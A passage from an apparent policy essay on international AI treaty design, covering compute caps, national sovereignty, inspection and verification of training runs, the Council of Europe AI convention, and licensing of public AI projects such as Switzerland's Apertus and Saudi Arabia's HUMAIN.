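D is control over data, C is control over computing infrastructure, M is control over models, and N is how well AI reflects local languages and values. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights (w) show how much the government cares about each. M depends partly on D multiplied by C, so a country with good data but few computers gets little control over models, as does a country with many computers but poor data.

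A training cap would mainly lower M and make extra computers less useful for raising it. It would do much less harm to N. SDAIA trained a competent Arabic model with 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and Switzerland could still train a new 8B model in more than a thousand languages. A country that mainly wants its language represented could accept a 10^24 cap, but not one that wants to match OpenAI. Singh and Sengupta think Saudi Arabia and the Emirates give unusually high weight to sovereignty.

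They also argue that no country can be fully independent, since even the United States and China rely on foreign suppliers. The cap would therefore take away independence that smaller countries only partly have. It would also restrict the leading countries, whereas the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons.

Two features of MIRI's draft weaken this reply to the complaint. First, the draft restricts research into training general-purpose models with dramatically less compute, which a country with one supercomputer might use to narrow the gap. DatologyAI's work on data selection, which the company says can cut training compute by a factor of four to ten, might be restricted. Second, the draft gives the United States and China a veto, so Switzerland would need consent from both for a permitted run and would have no vote on whether others receive it.

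Wider membership of the council, which the draft allows, would help with the veto. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further by giving an international organisation control of computing resources and every participating country significant power to monitor and halt dangerous development anywhere. That would protect small members from a deal between the two largest. It could also let any of them stop a harmless project for political reasons, so the system would need a quick way to overrule a bad-faith halt.

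### Would any state accept inspection?

Many states already accept inspections of valuable and sensitive technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 surveillance cameras. The United States and the Soviet Union's successors carried out hundreds of inspections of each other's nuclear forces in the first years of the START I treaty.

The Gulf developers HUMAIN and G42 agreed to American security and reporting requirements to get their chips, which suggests that buyers will accept conditions if they need the product. Counting chips is less intrusive than reading training code, but the two companies still accepted a foreign government's supervision of a national project.

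Governments that control the chips are under less pressure. No foreign supplier could make the United States accept inspections as a condition of getting NVIDIA chips, and China is building its own supply. MIRI's draft reflects their position by requiring consensus on the Executive Council for a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so either of the two founding members could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would have to rely on its intelligence services to detect violations by the other.

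Those services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips from its size and power use. Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below about 100 chips, but they consider this tolerable because 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A national machine is easy to find but very fast. At the efficiency of the Apertus run, Isambard-AI could reach the cap in about a week and Alps in less than four days. An annual report would arrive too late, so inspectors would need continuous measurements from such machines.

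No government is close to agreeing to such a treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as the United States and China notifying each other before large training runs. Nuclear inspections show that states can change their minds, usually after they come to fear each other.

### Equal thresholds with confidential reports

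A government could accept the same threshold as a company without publishing the same information. A ministry would report the size and dates of a large training run to a small group of cleared inspectors, who would confirm the figures and keep the purpose secret. A law could start with a duty to report and add a cap later.

Several methods could check compliance without exposing the data. Belfield describes one in which an auditor sends random mathematical challenges to chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work. Aguirre's proposed hardware would report only usage measurements.

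A duty to report large training runs would add very little work for Apertus's developers, who already publish more than it would require. For an Emirati ministry, which can now import American chips without a licence, it would be the first duty to tell any outsider about a large run. The treaty would have to require reports to go to an international body or another government, because otherwise a state could comply by reporting only to itself.

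This is the most promising compromise because it answers the worry about exemptions and most of the worry about secrecy. But a government would still be free to build a dangerous model after filing an honest report, unless the threshold also caps compute.

### Exemptions by use, and the Council of Europe convention

Lawmakers could instead base rules on what a model is for, whoever owns it. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes use-based restrictions rather than exemptions. Congress would name high-risk areas of government work and forbid the use of certain AI there by default. To use it, the president would have to submit a detailed plan and win approval.

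The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights comes closest to a treaty that already binds governments according to how they use AI. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its convention applies to public authorities and their contractors. Parties must have independent oversight and consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

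Activities that a party exempts on national security grounds must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. A secret police model is therefore still subject to some legal limits, though not to the convention's oversight. The convention excludes national defence, so it does not cover an army's model at all.

The convention opened for signature in September 2024. It takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It was still short of that number in 2025. Britain and Switzerland are among the signatories. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates took no part in the negotiations, so they can join only by invitation once the convention is in force.

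Rules on use suit the danger to citizens, because that danger depends on what officials do with a model. They are poor at limiting training, because a general-purpose model has no single use when training begins. The Abu Dhabi government could train a language model for schools and give it to the armed forces a year later. By then the training would be over, and a rule that exempted defence would not cover the military use.

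### Licensed public projects

A treaty could also ban large training runs but license a few public ones. The licence would name the project, its maximum compute and the people allowed to inspect it. Belfield argues that a joint project between the United States and its allies would be safer and more legitimate than separate projects run by companies or single countries. Aguirre also wants more government-developed AI, if it has democratic oversight and strong safety limits.

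A licence has to impose real conditions, or it becomes the exemption that the reader of the 2023 treaty objected to. Shared ownership helps a little, because one partner can object when another wants to skip a test. But all the partners in an alliance may want the same military advantage, and none of them represents the countries they fear. A licensing body that included people from outside the alliance would be a better judge.

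Switzerland could easily use such a licensing system. Apertus has a public purpose, named leaders and open records, and a licence for 2 × 10^25 FLOP would let the universities developing it continue for several years. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN would be harder to license because it sells to private customers and its chairman is the Crown Prince. If the licensing body refused HUMAIN but approved an American project with closer military ties, Saudi Arabia would have good reason to call the system unfair and leave.
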